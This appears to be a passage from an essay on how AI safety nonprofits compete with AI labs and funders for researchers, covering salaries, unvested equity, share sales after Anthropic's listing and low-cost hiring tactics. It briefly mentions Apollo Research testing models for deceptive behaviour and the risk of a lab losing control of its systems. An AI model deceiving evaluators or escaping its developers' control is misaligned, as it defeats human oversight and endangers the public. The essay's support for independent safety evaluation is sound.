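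In the essay, Carlsmith worried about coming to rely on a lab salary and about holding shares that would discourage taking positions that could hurt the company's business. Carlsmith planned to keep living in a way that would make it easy to leave. Carlsmith also accepted that Anthropic might already have too much of the safety community's talent, but decided to join anyway. A nonprofit could hardly have won Carlsmith over with a higher salary, because the job of shaping Claude exists only at Anthropic.

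Frazier and Chandar, who work at the University of Texas and Stanford, have watched friends and colleagues leave universities for AI companies but chose not to join the labs themselves. They argue that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Safety nonprofits can make the same argument to recruits, since outside experts are useful partly because they don't work for the companies they assess.

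Independence was also the main attraction for Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and wanted to show that independent checks are possible. Benton also wrote that many safety researchers at labs feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. In September, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels was also moving into independent safety research.

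Benton doesn't mention pay, so the essay doesn't show whether METR's high salaries made the move easier. They may well have, since someone who takes a job for its mission might still have had to turn it down if it paid $100,000.

Public explanations are also a biased sample, because people who join a lab for the money have little reason to write about it, and those who stay for the money have even less. The cases show that some people choose against their financial interest, but not how common that is.

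### How unvested equity keeps people at a lab

Employees who leave a lab normally keep their vested shares and forfeit the rest, so the incentive their shares give them to stay comes mostly from the unvested ones.

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $1.6 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. The share price doubles in the first year and then stays the same.

| Researcher leaves after | Value of shares kept | Value of shares given up |
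|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 2 years | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 3 years | $2.4 million | $0.8 million |
| 4 years | $3.2 million | none |

If the researcher leaves after a year for a nonprofit, they give up $800,000 in shares in each of the next three years. If the lab pays a salary of $350,000 and the nonprofit pays $200,000, they also lose $150,000 a year in salary, for a total loss of $950,000 a year. Raising the nonprofit's offer to $300,000 would close only about a tenth of the gap.

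The loss shrinks each year in this example, but companies often grant more shares before the first award has vested, so a valued employee may always have a large unvested holding. A rising share price increases its value. When Anthropic went public, its employees' unvested stock units were worth about $85 billion, an average of $16 million per person. Most employees probably had much less, but many would still have found it expensive to leave.

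Equity can keep people at a lab even if they don't want the money for themselves. One Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith's essay had pledged half of their equity to charity and valued being able to direct that money to good causes. Someone in that position can't donate shares they forfeit by leaving, so they have more reason to stay if they think their donations do a lot of good.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety after four months, even though none of the equity would vest for another two. If Coxon's award was close to the company average of $830,000 a year, and six months' worth would have vested at once, staying two more months would have been worth about $415,000. Coxon still had equity in a previous employer, OpenAI, which may have softened the loss. Mills presumed that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after their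 stock vested, since they had been at their companies for years.

When candidates have less urgent reasons to leave their current employer, a nonprofit can reduce their loss of unvested shares by being flexible about start dates. If $400,000 of shares vest each year in quarterly installments, a candidate who starts a month later to catch the next installment keeps $100,000. That could be worth more to them than a large raise, and the nonprofit only has to wait a month.

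### What a share sale changes

Before a company goes public, employees may own vested shares worth millions but have no easy way to sell them, so they may still need a lab salary to cover expenses such as a mortgage. A company-run sale or a stock-market listing lets them turn some of the shares into cash.

An employee with $5 million of vested Anthropic shares could sell some of them to supplement a nonprofit salary. Suppose the household spends $150,000 a year and the nonprofit salary leaves $75,000 after tax. Selling the 10% that Anthropic allowed on the first trading day would raise $500,000. If tax takes 40%, the remaining $300,000 would cover the household's shortfall for four years, or all its spending for two years if the employee instead founded an organization and took no salary.

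The sale does not release unvested shares, so it most helps long-serving employees, who have the most vested stock. Most of Anthropic's staff joined in 2025 or 2026. If their shares vest over four years, as is common, then when the company listed, most of them still had more unvested than vested shares from their first award.

Selling lab shares can also remove a conflict of interest. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they conclude that it isn't. That concern applies to a former lab employee who joins an outside evaluator while still holding the lab's shares. Once the shares trade publicly, a nonprofit can ask a recruit to sell them as soon as the company's rules allow.

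It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's listing will lead people to found or join nonprofits. Benton and Coxon both left more than two months before trading began on 19 November 2026, so neither could have used money from the listing. Employees can't sell more of their stock until Anthropic announces its 2026 earnings, and some may wait for that before deciding what to do next. Many of those who leave will probably retire, start ordinary companies or join another lab.

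Not every safety group will accept donations from the new wealth. METR takes no money from frontier labs or their employees, to protect its independence, so a current employee could not give it the proceeds of their shares. It could still hire people who no longer need a lab salary because of the listing.

### When funders outbid their grantees

Safety nonprofits also lose people to the foundations that fund them. A former chief economist of IDinsight, a global development research nonprofit, described a "steady drumbeat" of talented people leaving for funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. The economist had seen this at IDinsight and at Rethink Priorities, a research group whose board they sit on. They attributed it to foundations' larger budgets rather than to careful judgment about where people are most useful. The economist saw no need for funders to pay more to attract equally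 good people, because they found giving money away easier and more enjoyable than raising it.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the funder regularly compares its pay with that of other foundations and with jobs of similar responsibility. The funder has also begun to offer modest severance pay to staff who leave voluntarily. This is meant to loosen the "golden handcuffs" of a high salary, which can keep people in a job even without equity once they have rent and childcare costs to match. For example, someone earning $200,000 who received three months' pay would get $50,000, enough to cover the first year's pay cut from moving to a $150,000 job.

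The grantmaker said that several colleagues had left for lower-paid jobs at nonprofits over the previous year, but couldn't say whether more would leave if Coefficient Giving paid less. Some moves by its AI researchers fit that account. Carlsmith mentions two colleagues who left in 2025, Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought and Lukas Finnveden for Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote reports on AI timelines and AI takeover at Open Philanthropy, is now a researcher at METR. All three went to nonprofits, though Carlsmith himself went to a lab.

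Whether funders do harm by hiring from grantees depends on where the person is more useful. Grantmakers are scarce too, and funders have been hiring them quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. But if a nonprofit loses the only person who can supervise its juniors, the funder may be able to make more grants and have fewer good groups to fund.

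A foundation can close this gap by cutting its own salaries or by approving higher ones at the organizations it supports. Coefficient Giving already encourages strong grantees to request higher salaries. Raising grantees' pay costs more, but it also helps the nonprofits compete with labs.

An economist who criticized pay at both funders suggested that they publish statistics on the jobs and salaries their staff had before joining and after leaving. If most new hires came from better-paid private-sector jobs, the funders would be bringing talent into the nonprofit world, but the criticism would be much stronger if most came from lower-paid jobs at grantees.

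### What a small organization can offer instead

A nonprofit can hire where the people it needs already live. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, planned to open a Washington office in June 2026. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) attributes the plan to interest from the US government, but the office also lets Apollo recruit policy staff who would not move. In the Mexican hiring experiment, the lower salary deterred people mainly when the job was far from home. A founder outside the Bay Area may be able to hire a good local researcher with a settled family for much less than the same person would want to relocate. METR instead offers relocation support, which costs more.

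An organization that can't afford a full-time senior researcher may be able to hire one as an adviser for one day a week. At a full-time rate of $300,000 a year, this would cost $60,000 and could be enough to supervise two junior researchers. Confidentiality and employers' rules will often prevent lab employees from doing this, so the adviser is more likely to come from a university or another nonprofit. If the adviser already supervises as many people as they can, the arrangement only moves the shortage elsewhere. Some operations jobs also suit part-time work. In 2024, METR was open to hiring its recruiter part-time.

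Experienced people often want about two years of funding before they leave a stable job. A founder with a one-year grant can ask for a longer one, delay the senior hire until more money arrives, or promise three months' pay if the funding runs out. For someone on $200,000, that promise means holding $50,000 in reserve, or $60,000 with employer taxes and benefits, which is a tenth of a $600,000 grant. The organization spends the reserve only if the funding runs out, whereas a raise of the same size would cost that much every year. Some funders don't pay for contingencies, so the founder should get the funder's approval first.

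Apollo Research tells applicants that it sets its own research agenda, decides what it publishes, and is a small organization where they will work directly with frontier labs. Freedom to publish was worth about 20% of salary to the biologists in Stern's study, and it may be worth more to a safety researcher who wants to criticize a lab's products. Offering this freedom costs a founder almost nothing, though direct work with labs takes time to arrange.

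A small group can avoid competing for established researchers by finding good people before they have a reputation. According to MATS Research, employers rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues because supervision is so scarce that they can't risk a hiring mistake. Some employers suggested trial periods of about four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship. Others found even three months too short to tell who could work independently. A paid four-week trial at an annual rate of $100,000 costs about $7,700 before on-costs. But few people with a secure job can take a month off for a trial, so trials work better for junior staff than for senior staff.

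Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that for-profit companies can attract different and arguably better people, because they can offer shares and pay market salaries with less scrutiny. Apollo became a public-benefit corporation in January 2026, citing growing demand for its research and evaluations. Offering shares works only if the organization has something to sell. Even then, recruits must weigh shares in a new company that may never make a profit against Anthropic shares they can sell on the stock market.
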